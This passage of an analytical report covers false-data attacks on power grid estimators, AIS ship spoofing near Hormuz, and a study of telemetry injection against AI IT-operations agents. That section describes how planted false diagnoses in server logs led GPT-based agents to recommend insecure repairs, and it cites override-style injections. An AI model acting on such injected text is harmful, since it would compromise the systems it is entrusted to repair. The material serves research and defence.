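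Liu, Wu and Liu found a weakness in three attacks of this kind, all of which replace every reading with the output of a neural network. The network learns to predict readings with as little error as possible, so it reproduces the regular patterns and leaves out most of the random noise. The false readings therefore fit the equations better than real ones do. In simulations on 14-bus and 118-bus grids, the typical chi-square total was 4 to 44 times lower during an attack than in normal operation.

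The standard test raises an alarm only when the total is too high, and it caught at most 5 percent of these attacks. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit, and the resulting two-sided test caught 89 to 99 percent, with a false positive rate of about 4 percent. It needed no examples of attacks. Its detection rate fell to between 70 and 88 percent when the meters' errors were correlated or did not follow a normal distribution.

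This check would probably not stop Xiao and Weng's attack or the original attack from 2009, because both add a change to genuine readings and so keep the genuine noise. An attacker who knew about the lower limit might also add artificial noise, a case Liu, Wu and Liu did not test.

Detectors that learn from examples of attacks have trouble recognising unfamiliar attacks. Liu, Wu and Liu trained three detectors on the 2009 type of attack, and all three recognised it almost perfectly. One found practically none of the newer attacks, and the best found only some. Hoque and colleagues got a similar result when they let the attacker search for false readings that a trained detector would miss. The detector caught 26 percent of these, and 53 percent after they retrained it on similar examples.

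### Slow changes

Operators can also watch how the estimate changes over time. A sudden jump of 4 degrees in one angle is suspicious even if every reading fits. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector that predicts the next estimate from the recent trend and raises an alarm when the errors add up. It caught sudden shifts almost immediately. But if the attacker introduced the error slowly enough, the trend adapted to the false data.

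They compared it with a second detector, which ignores speed and asks whether the estimated state resembles past ones. Normal states follow a small number of patterns, six in the 14-bus grid. This comes from the physics of power flow, and it remained true when the researchers made the load at each bus vary at its own rate. A false shift at one bus usually breaks these patterns. The researchers ran 50 attacks at each speed, and aimed for a false positive rate of 5 percent:

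| Added error per step | Trend detector, 14 buses | Pattern detector, 14 buses | Trend detector, 118 buses | Pattern detector, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The pattern detector is clearly better at catching slow attacks, but it missed half of the slowest ones on the larger grid. An attacker who controls enough meters could also shift the readings for several buses together to mimic a normal change in load.

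Slow attacks are also a problem for control systems that act without an operator. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady, and wide-area control damps swings of power between distant regions. Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, calculated the most damaging false readings an attacker could send to such controllers without changing any reading fast enough to trigger the detector. They assumed the attacker knew the controllers and the detector's limits.

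In simulations of 39-bus and 118-bus grids with fixed limits, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.5 hertz within ten seconds, enough for protective relays to start disconnecting equipment. Tighter limits learned from normal operation delayed this by about 5 to 10 seconds but did not prevent it with any of the four detectors tested. The limits restricted the change per step but not the total drift, so Haider and colleagues recommend monitoring both.

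### Defences and what they cost the attacker

One defence is to secure some of the meters so that an attacker cannot change their readings. If the operators of the triangle secure only the meter on the line from A to C, the attacker can no longer shift the angle at A, but can still shift the angle at B by raising the second reading and lowering the third. If they secure any two of the three meters, no undetectable attack is possible.

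Operators must generally protect at least as many readings as there are unknowns, and those readings must together determine the whole state. The attacker then has to break into at least one protected meter. This defense is demanding for operators too. In the 118-bus grid that Hoque and colleagues used, operators would have to secure at least 235 of 700 measurements. Protecting fewer still prevents some attacks, and Xiao and Weng's results suggest that it also makes learned attacks much less reliable. As with log messages, encryption alone does not protect a meter that the attacker can get into.

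Operators can also add independent sensors. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the phase angle at a bus directly, using a precise clock. With a PMU at A, the attacker in the example would have to falsify its reading as well as those of the two line meters. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how separate the PMU is. If its data travels through the same gateway as the other readings, one break-in is still enough. Haider and colleagues assume an attacker can intercept and replace unencrypted PMU data on its way to the control centre.

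Operators can also defend the grid by making the attacker's knowledge out of date. Some lines have equipment that changes how easily they carry power, and operators can adjust it at unpredictable times, which changes *H*. Suppose they raise the setting of the line from A to B by 20 percent. To shift the angle at A by 0.1, the attacker must now add 0.12 to the third reading instead of 0.1. An attacker who doesn't know about the change and adds 0.1 leaves residuals of about 0.006, which reveal the attack only if meter noise is smaller. Larger adjustments would produce larger residuals, but they also redirect real power. Operators would have to change the settings again before an attacker who learns from past readings could collect enough new data.

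Liu, Wu and Liu note that secure communication channels, PMUs and adjustable lines require new equipment or changes to the grid. Their two-sided test needs only data the estimator already produces, but it stops fewer kinds of attack.

### Stuxnet

All of these detection rates for consistent false data come from simulated grids, in which the attackers started with access and knowledge that would be hard to obtain. The best-known case of false readings outside a simulation occurred at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, not in a power grid. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them while it sabotaged the plant's centrifuges, so the monitoring systems showed nothing unusual.

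An attacker can replay old meter readings without solving any equations. The old readings were all true at the same moment, so they are consistent with each other, and they contain real noise, so they would also pass a two-sided test. But the attacker has to replace all the related readings at once. In the triangle, replaying an old value on one meter while the other two reported live values would usually produce a residual.

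Network monitoring can detect some replays. Hoque and colleagues examined recorded traffic, including staged attacks, from real and virtual substations. Their detector used only the type and timing of messages, not the values inside them. It caught 87 percent of the periods with replayed messages but only 11 percent of those in which an attacker had changed a value. Its false positive rate was 2.4 percent. Malicious code inside a controller can avoid this kind of detection by putting old values into new messages.

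Xiao and Weng cite Stuxnet as evidence that attacks on power systems are feasible. Stuxnet shows that attackers can falsify readings inside an industrial plant, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so consistently across the many substations of a grid.

### The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, the purpose was purely destructive. CERT Polska attributes the attack to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, but the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

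At the wind and solar farms, the attackers cut off data rather than falsifying it. They disabled the controllers that connect each farm to the regional grid operator, usually by installing corrupted software that made the devices restart endlessly. They also gave other communication equipment unreachable network addresses. The operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped.

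The attackers also reset the farms' firewalls, which erased records of their actions and kept investigators from recovering complete logs. At the large heating plant, they tried to destroy data on the company's computers, but security software blocked the attempt.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers used direct commands to shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, though the heat supply continued. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* quotes the plant's staff as saying somebody had switched the controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* lists other actions at this plant, all of which made network equipment unreachable.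 This again cut off data without falsifying it.

During the Polish attack, operators could tell at once that data from the farms had stopped, whereas false data injection works only if nobody notices. Papers on false data injection still sometimes cite the attack as an example of the threat. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, mentions it as a sign of how stealthy such attacks have become.

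Missing data can still make false data harder to detect. If the triangle loses any one of its three meters, two readings remain for two unknowns. The estimator can then fit any pair of values exactly, so the residual is always zero, and an attacker needs to change only one meter to shift the estimate.

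## False ship positions in the Strait of Hormuz

False ship positions are easier to produce than false power grid meter readings because an attacker doesn't have to break into a system. Ships report their own positions by radio, and the people who receive the reports cannot verify them. In November 2026, public maps showed a tanker that probably never existed sailing past a US naval blockade.

### How ships report their positions

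Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course every few seconds to few minutes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, requires AIS on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. Nearby ships, coastal stations and satellites pick up the messages, and companies such as MarineTraffic combine them into live maps.

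The position in an AIS message comes from the ship's satellite navigation receiver, usually GPS. Someone on board or ashore enters the rest, including the name, the call sign and a radio identity number called the MMSI. Large ships also have an IMO number, which they keep for life. AIS messages have no digital signature, so an AIS receiver can check the format but not whether the named ship sent the message or whether the position is true.

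A false position can arise in several ways:

| What happens | What the crew sees | Ships affected |
|---|---|---|
| Someone transmits a counterfeit GPS signal | The same false position that AIS broadcasts | Usually many in one area |
| A crew falsifies its own AIS messages | The true position | One |
| Someone invents a ship | There is no crew | No real ship |

GPS spoofing works because satellite signals are weak when they reach a ship, and civilian signals generally carry no digital signature. A nearby transmitter can override them with a stronger counterfeit. The ship's receiver then calculates a wrong position, and its AIS transmitter broadcasts it. In the observation model, the error enters at the instrument, before the AIS message is created.

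*GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a case far from any war. One night in January 2026, at least seven ships near Long Beach appeared to jump from place to place. One large container ship briefly reported a speed of more than 100 knots. Another vessel's AIS stopped for nearly an hour, probably because its receiver had no valid position to send. The likely cause was a GPS test. All the ships reached port safely.

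### The Khat Shekan

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In July, the US reimposed a blockade on Iranian ports. According to FleetLeaks' *Sanctioned Iranian Tanker Evades US Blockade, Delivers LPG to China* (2026), the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran had tracked no loaded Iranian crude tankers past the blockade by late October, though about nine small gas tankers had got through.

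A crude tanker would therefore have been a first, but people expected an attempt to break the blockade. On 19 November, FleetLeaks' *Iran Preparing To Break US Naval Blockade With 'Oil Tanker Caravan'* (2026) relayed an Iranian news agency's report that dozens of loaded tankers would soon challenge it. The next day, Iran's foreign minister said the blockade had to be broken.

Early on Sunday 22 November, Iranian time, a vessel named Khat Shekan, Persian for "line breaker", appeared on MarineTraffic south of the island of Qeshm. It had an Iranian MMSI and a stated draught of 22.5 metres, about right for a large, heavily loaded tanker. Gooya News (2026), a Persian-language news site, treated the ship as real and asked whether the US would stop it or ignore it. Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) was online before 11 a.m. Central European Time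 that day.

The signal continued anyway, and by Monday it had apparently passed the US forces. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quoted analysts who thought the position was very likely fake and the ship might not exist. MarineTraffic, whose map had displayed the position, also concluded that someone had spoofed the AIS signal. TankerTrackers, a company that follows oil shipments, said the tanker did not exist.

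The ship was recognizable as fake because it had no IMO number and no recorded voyages before that weekend, and it did not appear on Kpler, Vortexa, Starboard or several other tracking services. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) adds that its call sign belonged to the Stolt Bobcat, a chemical tanker then in Spain, and that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements.

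These findings are not all independent. A service that builds its list from registered ships would leave out any ship without an IMO number, so the missing number may explain some of the other absences. The satellite images are stronger evidence because they depend on neither AIS nor a register. The stated arrival time is weaker evidence because the sources disagree about the destination. FleetLeaks says the ship would have had to reach Nigeria within hours, but Bloomberg reported its destination as Zhoushan in China.

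Nobody has established who was responsible. Analysts told Bloomberg that Iran may have wanted to show that it could still make ship tracking harder. A prank is also possible. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* describes other invented ships in the area, with names such as Jersey Devil 404 and Dead Wallet Crew and no obvious practical purpose. The false positions may not have been broadcast by radio, since tracking services also take in data over the internet from receivers run by volunteers.

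A mistake could have had serious consequences, because within days of the ship's appearance President Trump said that any Iranian ship trying to breach the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". None of these accounts reports that US forces reacted to the signal.

### The scale of the interference

False ship positions were a problem near Hormuz well before the war. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, a Georgia Tech study (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026), analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 to look for counterfeit GPS signals that shift the reported positions of many ships at once.

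For each ship, the researchers' program predicted the next position from the current speed and heading, then corrected the prediction with each new report. It flagged a reported position that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was on land. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers only about 370 metres a minute, so ordinary manoeuvres stay well within these limits. The researchers counted an episode only if the program flagged at least 70 percent of a ship's positions in half an hour. They then looked for places where episodes from different ships overlapped.

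The researchers found 17,936 episodes of false positions on 2,663 ships, and 31 zones where the problem persisted. The evidence of spoofing was strong in 22 of the zones, and outside reports supported it in 13 of those. Some ships seemed to sail in near-perfect circles, and others appeared to be at an airport in Jordan. The ships in a typical zone came from 30 flag states, so their crews were probably not colluding. To check for false alarms, the researchers also examined 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, where their program typically flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of ships.

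The Strait of Hormuz was one of the 13 zones, and the anomalies there lasted for days at a time more than a year before the war. Raymaker and colleagues describe the same waters in 2026 as among the most disrupted GPS environments in the world.

The disruption has varied a lot from week to week. According to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) by UKMTO, a British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, reports of satellite navigation interference peaked in March and were still below that level in early August. In July, The Maritime Executive's *Dark Transits of Hormuz and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route* reported that AIS spoofing had resumed after a lull of about two weeks. False identities are also common. In a list of about 40 ships that had crossed the strait, UKMTO marked five as claiming a false flag.

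### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

In May 2025, the MSC Antonia, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. It was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars.

Before the grounding, the ship's AIS track jumped from its real route to a straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found that ships near Port Sudan had jumped to false tracks along the same latitude as this line in January 2025, matching it to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. On 21 January, the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 ships around it jumped to these false tracks at overlapping times. The matching latitude suggests that the same source was still operating in May.

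This is good evidence that the MSC Antonia received a false signal, but weaker evidence that the signal caused the grounding. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, says in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) that the grounding has been "attributed" to spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues cite trade press reports that call spoofing likely or suspected. None of these accounts gives the findings of an official investigation. AIS data cannot show whether an officer or an autopilot followed the false position, or whether anyone on the bridge noticed the problem.

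### Automated systems that use AIS

Tracking maps, sanctions checks, estimates of oil exports and collision warnings all use AIS. No published account of these incidents documents an automated decision that caused harm because of false AIS data. The closest case is the map that displayed the Khat Shekan, but people drew the conclusions from it.

False ship identities are a plausible but undemonstrated risk to automated sanctions checks. The National (2026) describes a "zombie" ship that broadcast the identity of the Jamal, a gas tanker scrapped the year before. Screening systems, insurers and port authorities mainly identify ships by IMO number, so a sanctioned ship that broadcasts an unsanctioned ship's number could pass an automated check. The National does not name a check that the zombie ship passed.

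Estimates of oil exports can be wrong if they rely on AIS alone. After the war began, AIS data suggested that tanker traffic through the strait had almost stopped, but Douglas notes in *DANUBE* that Iranian-linked ships kept crossing, partly by spoofing. Kpler relies mainly on satellite images, according to AFP's *Iranian oil leaves Gulf despite US blockade*. It found that four Iranian tankers carrying seven million barrels had crossed on 1 June with their transmitters off. It published the finding three days later, a delay that may be acceptable for estimating trade but would be too long for a navy.

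Ships' navigation displays can show the AIS positions of other vessels and warn of a possible collision. A false position could cause a needless warning or hide a real danger. Officers can check the display against their own radar and what they see from the bridge, which don't depend on the other ship's GPS.

### Checking a reported position

Track checks like those in the Georgia Tech study are easy to run because they need only AIS data. They work best against sudden jumps and can miss slow drift. If a counterfeit signal pulls a ship's reported position away from the true one at 1 knot, the position is wrong by 18.5 kilometres after ten hours, but the error has grown by only about 30 metres a minute, and the predicted position has shifted with it. Slow false data defeats trend detectors in power grids in the same way. The study also excluded anomalies that affected only one ship, so its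 method would not have exposed the Khat Shekan.

Satellite radar can check a ship's reported position at night and through cloud, without relying on the ship's transmissions. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes such a check on the Skipper, a 333-metre tanker. On 6 July, a European radar satellite passed over the position the Skipper was broadcasting and detected no vessel there. Two days later, TankerTrackers located the ship at an oil terminal on Iran's Kharg Island, while its AIS track led towards Iraqi waters.

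Radar is better at disproving a ship's reported position than at confirming its identity, because a radar image can show a large ship but not its name. Satellites also pass over a given spot only at intervals, so a false track may go unchecked for hours or days.

Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, so a suitable receiver can reject counterfeits that lack a valid signature. An attacker may still be able to rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay, which shifts the calculated position. Signatures also don't stop a crew from falsifying its own AIS messages or a person from inventing a ship, since neither requires satellite signals. According to RNTF, the British government wants ships to be able to use eLoran, a land-based radio navigation system, as an additional source of position data.

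### When honest ships go silent

Insurers, banks and ship registries were once advised to look for gaps in AIS tracks as a sign of smuggling. Lloyd's List reported that some tankers then kept transmitting but sent false positions. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably done this, depending on how strict the test was. One was the Hyperion, which reported false positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the route showed nothing unusual. People in the port could see the ship, so the false track could fool only distant observers.

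In 2026, many ships on legitimate voyages near Hormuz also switched off their transmitters. The Kiku, a Greek-owned supertanker carrying Qatari crude, stopped transmitting off Dubai on 31 July, following a new practice of crossing the strait at night with a US military escort. An Iranian drone had hit the ship a month earlier without exploding, according to FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Outmaneuver Iran* (2026). In early July, the data company Windward estimated that about 40 percent of traffic through the strait was "dark", meaning it crossed without AIS.

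Silence is much weaker evidence of smuggling when many honest ships also go silent. Suppose that 10 percent of ships are smugglers and that half of them go silent. If only 1 percent of honest ships go silent, a silent ship has an 85 percent chance of being a smuggler. If 40 percent of honest ships do, the chance falls to 12 percent, barely above the 10 percent for all ships. A screening system that still assumed the 1 percent rate would mostly flag honest ships.

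Silent ships also distort traffic counts. In the week to 7 August, UKMTO counted 39 crossings from AIS data, about 4 percent of the prewar level, and noted that its figures left out silent crossings. If 40 percent of ships were silent that week, the true number was about 65. That would still be far below the prewar level, so silence cannot explain most of the fall. But the silent share changes quickly, so a fixed correction would not work for long. Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) listed six crossings on 17 September, none of them silent.

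Sharma (2026), in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, points out that a tanker that stops broadcasting its position is still visible to radar and satellites, and that its operator may later have to prove it did so for security rather than to hide. On 25 November, Press TV's *Tanker violating transit rules catches fire in Hormuz Strait* (2026) carried the Iranian navy's statement that a tanker had caught fire after switching off its navigation systems and entering a prohibited area. The navy presented the switch-off as a violation, but a tanker might have done this there to avoid an Iranian attack.

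## Error messages that mislead IT operations agents

Any visitor to a website can add to its owner's monitoring data, because servers record parts of the requests they receive. Pasquini and colleagues used this to mislead AI agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. In their tests, an outsider who could only send requests to a public website got the agents to recommend a harmful repair in 90 percent of attempts.

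### The agent and the attacker

When an online shop goes offline, it loses money until someone finds the cause. On-call engineers have usually done this work, but some companies now give part of it to agents. An alert usually starts the agent, though some also start when a user reports a problem or run on a schedule.

The agent then reads monitoring data, diagnoses the problem and submits a fix. It can also run commands on the system. In CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini said that such agents have administrator-level privileges, so they can install software or change how a network routes its traffic.

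The attacker in the study has no privileges. They do not know which model the agent uses, which parts of a request end up in the logs, or whether a person reviews the repairs. They know only what any outsider can find out, such as which server software the website runs. The attack works on any system that has such an agent, a public interface, and at least one record containing something a visitor supplied.

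Earlier attacks on network defenders trained by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, required the attacker to already have access to part of the system. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021), the attacker acts from machines they have already compromised. *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* (Burbano) assumes that the attacker has partly compromised the defending agent itself.

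### How failed requests put text into logs

Engineers need details when a request fails, so a well-designed application records them, including untrusted fields such as the username a visitor typed in a failed login.

Suppose someone on a social network tries to follow a user called "blue door", who does not exist. The server might log "Follow failed: user blue door is not registered", which is accurate and correctly formatted. But the person could have typed a sentence about the server instead of a name, and an agent looking for the cause of the errors would then read that sentence among the evidence.

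Pasquini and colleagues automated this kind of telemetry injection with a tool called AIOpsDoom. One part lists the places where a website accepts input. The other sends requests that are likely to fail and puts the attacker's text in many fields, because the attacker cannot see which fields the server records.

For every 100 requests, AIOpsDoom produced about 75 log or trace entries containing the text on a test social network, but only 22 on a hotel booking site and 6 on an online shop. (One request can produce several entries.) A burst of errors is useful to the attacker here because it sets off the alarm that starts the agent, whereas attackers usually try to avoid setting off alarms.

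### False diagnoses

AIOpsDoom injects text that combines a plausible but false explanation of the errors with a recommended repair that would make sense if the explanation were true, but would leave the system less secure. In one example, the explanation was that pages were missing because the web server's support for encryption was outdated. The recommended repair was to upgrade the server from a new software source, which the attacker controlled.

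The attacker caused the errors and so knows roughly what the agent will investigate, which helps in writing the explanation. Pasquini and colleagues used a language model to write the texts, giving it the results of a scan of the target, the alert they expected to trigger and the repair they wanted the agent to make.

Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which is meant to replace the agent's task with another one, a false diagnosis in an error message leaves the task in place. The agent is still looking for the cause of the incident and a way to fix it, and the message appears to provide both.

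Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking happens when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the intended work. Pasquini's example in CyberWire is a robot vacuum that earns points for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. The vacuum's designers left that loophole by accident, whereas someone using AIOpsDoom plants a shortcut on purpose.

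The comparison is fairly loose because nobody rewarded the agents during the tests. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents relied on a false statement because it appeared in the logs and matched the symptoms. Pasquini and colleagues did not test whether the agents chose the false diagnosis because it saved work.

Pasquini and colleagues mention other uses of the same method in the extended version of their paper. An attacker could commit sabotage, for example by getting the agent to misconfigure a database, or feed the agent false data to keep it from noticing real incidents.

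### How the agent made the false diagnosis more convincing

In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues describe step by step, the agent was investigating a burst of errors on the social network. It first looked at metrics for network errors, lost packets and memory use. At the fifth step it read the web server's logs, where the false diagnosis about encryption appeared in place of a username. It read the traces at the next step, then adopted the diagnosis and recommended the attacker's repair.

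The agent also named the exact version of the web server, which it had found while examining the system, not in the attacker's text. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add such details, and they warn that the details could help a false diagnosis get past a human reviewer or another model that checks repairs. They did not test either kind of review.

The version number was correct, but it did not support the diagnosis. A "page not found" error normally means that the server received and understood the request, which usually would not have happened if encryption had failed. An engineer might notice this, but one in a hurry could easily take the correct version number as a sign that the agent had investigated properly.

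A reviewer could guard against this by checking where each part of the diagnosis came from. The version number came from the system itself, but the claim that this version caused the errors came only from a field where visitors enter usernames. The reviewer does not need to know anything about encryption to check this.

### What the tests measured

The researchers ran their tests in AIOpsLab, a test environment from Microsoft with realistic applications and ready-made agents. They varied four things:

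- **Application:** a social network (SocialNet), an online shop (AstronomyShop) or a hotel booking site (HotelReservation).
- **Agent framework:** ReAct, or Flash, which adds supervision of the agent's workflow and can use lessons from past failures.
- **Model:** OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.
- **Harmful repair:** adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting.

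This gave 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times, for 180 trials, and reset the application before every trial. The applications had no faults of their own. An alert sounded when more than 100 requests failed within a minute, and the agent then had up to 35 actions to submit a repair.

An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted, so the success rate does not measure how often an attacker went on to take over a system. The researchers used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to classify whether the repairs matched. They checked 20 of its classifications by hand and found no mistakes, although a sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of several percent.

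The attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials:

| Condition | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| ReAct | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| Flash | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |
| Downgrade a service | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Add a malicious software source | 53 of 60 | 88% |
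| Weaken a security setting | 53 of 60 | 88% |

The application made the most difference. On the hotel site, the attacker's text could reach the agent only through web addresses in traces. Web addresses cannot contain spaces and some other characters, so software replaced these characters with codes, which garbled the text. The downgrade may have worked best because it looks most like an ordinary repair. Engineers often return to an older version when a new one causes trouble.

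The attack succeeded less often with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o, but most of the difference came from the hotel site, where it succeeded in 21 of 30 trials with GPT-4.1 and 28 of 30 with GPT-4o. On the other two applications, where the text was less garbled, GPT-4.1 was only slightly harder to mislead, with 55 successful attacks in 60 trials compared with 58 for GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are safer, because GPT-4.1 was more likely to detect that the log entries looked wrong, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

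An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt on the hotel site had an independent 82 percent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 97 percent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because whatever made the first attempt fail might also affect the second.

The attack also worked with a different alert trigger and with no alert at all. Pasquini and colleagues ran Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination hardest to mislead, on a fixed schedule with no alert. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, compared with 37 of 45 for the same combination in the main experiment. When failed logins triggered the alert instead, the attack succeeded in ten of ten trials, all on the social network.

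### Why some attacks failed

The researchers sorted 20 failed attacks into three groups. The success rates imply only 18 failures, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

| Application | Text never reached the agent | Agent ignored the text or gave it little weight | Agent recognised an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AstronomyShop | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| HotelReservation | 4 | 6 | 3 |

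The agents recognised an attack in only four cases, about 2 percent of all trials. In nine others, the agent never saw the attacker's text. This was the main reason attacks failed on the online shop, which produces a large amount of monitoring data that outsiders cannot influence. The agent could therefore reach its own conclusion without opening any record containing the false diagnosis.

This kind of protection is mostly luck, because a more thorough agent would read more of the logs and might be more likely to come across the attacker's text.

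### Why ordinary prompt injections failed

Pasquini and colleagues also tested ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or requests to play a character without rules. They combined each one with a harmful repair and delivered it the same way as the false diagnoses. They ran each injection three times on the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, a combination on which every false diagnosis had succeeded. The model's external safety filters were switched off.

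None of the injections succeeded. In 54 percent of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. It ignored the text in 43 percent, and in 4 percent it ran out of actions before submitting a repair.

The researchers' main explanation is that developers have trained modern models to resist familiar injections. An order to ignore earlier instructions also stands out in a server log. A false diagnosis doesn't belong there either, but it resembles the information the agent is looking for. In the same study, two commercial or open-source filters for prompt injection missed every false diagnosis, and a third caught only 15 percent.

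The extended version suggests another reason, which is that the large volume of monitoring data dilutes the injected text. Dilution cannot explain the difference between the two attacks, because the same tool delivered both into the same logs.

The comparison does not show which feature of the false diagnoses made them work, because the standard injections both contained suspicious phrases and lacked any explanation of the errors. A third version that made a plain recommendation, without suspicious phrases or an explanation, would have helped separate the two effects. If it had often succeeded, the false explanation would matter less than the absence of anything that looked like an attack.

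### Newer models

Pasquini and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. They released their paper in August 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, by which time companies had released several newer generations of models. The 90 percent figure is therefore not a good estimate for an agent that a company would install today.

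No one appears to have published a direct replication with newer models. In November 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* still cited the original results for both the attack and the defence. *LogJack* (2026) and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested related attacks through cloud and security logs, but used different texts and tasks.

### How AIOpsShield removes outside text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes text supplied by outsiders before the agent reads the data, without checking whether the text is malicious.

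This would be impossible in many other uses of language models, such as summarising web pages, where the assistant has to read text written by strangers. But an application produces a limited set of log messages, most in a fixed format, and the researchers argue that an agent rarely needs a visitor's exact words to find a fault.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield uses AIOpsDoom's tools to send the application requests that contain a unique marker string instead of a false diagnosis. AIOpsShield then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including altered forms of it. An outsider can write to any field where the marker appears.

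Next, AIOpsShield creates a template for each kind of record that contained the marker. Records in a strict data format have named fields, so a simple program can derive the template. For looser log messages, a language model writes a search pattern that separates the fixed words from the parts that change. AIOpsShield gives the model five versions of each message, with different random characters in place of the marker, so that the pattern will also match unusual text. It then tests the pattern on these examples and has the model try again if the pattern fails.

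When the agent later requests data, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the untrusted fields with labels:

| Original log entry | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Login failed: user *blue door* is not registered | Login failed: user *User#12* is not registered |
| Login failed: user *blue door* is not registered | Login failed: user *User#12* is not registered |
| Login failed: user *green gate* is not registered | Login failed: user *User#13* is not registered |

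The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether 500 failed logins involved one username or 500 different ones. The original records remain in storage, where engineers can read them.

AIOpsShield created 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel site. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

The researchers also checked whether agents could still do their normal work with AIOpsShield, using 12 tasks from AIOpsLab and no attacks. An agent with Flash and GPT-4.1 solved the tasks in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference is too small to mean much, but the test could not have detected every kind of harm. The agent never solved five of the 12 tasks, with or without AIOpsShield, so its results on them could not have been worse.

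All 12 tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user. An agent can diagnose either one without knowing what visitors typed, but some other faults depend on that text. If a shop's search page crashes whenever a customer types an apostrophe, the agent would see only that some searches cause crashes. An engineer with the original logs could find the pattern quickly.

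### What AIOpsShield can miss

AIOpsShield protects only the fields it found during setup. A record that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged, so a single missed route is enough for an attack. Software updates can create such gaps because a new release may add or reword log messages, so operators would need to repeat the setup after updates.

A stricter version could withhold every record it does not recognise. This would close the gap but also hide unfamiliar error messages, which may be the most useful ones during a new kind of failure.

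Pasquini and colleagues consider missed routes unlikely if the operators do the setup thoroughly. The operators can read the application's source code and add places that the automatic search overlooked, while an attacker usually has to explore from outside. But an attacker needs only one route that the operators missed.

The test did not settle this question, because AIOpsShield searched for routes with the same tools that AIOpsDoom used to attack. The perfect result shows that the templates worked on the routes those tools found, but it is much weaker evidence about how many routes remained. An attacker with a different search method might find a route that the tools missed.

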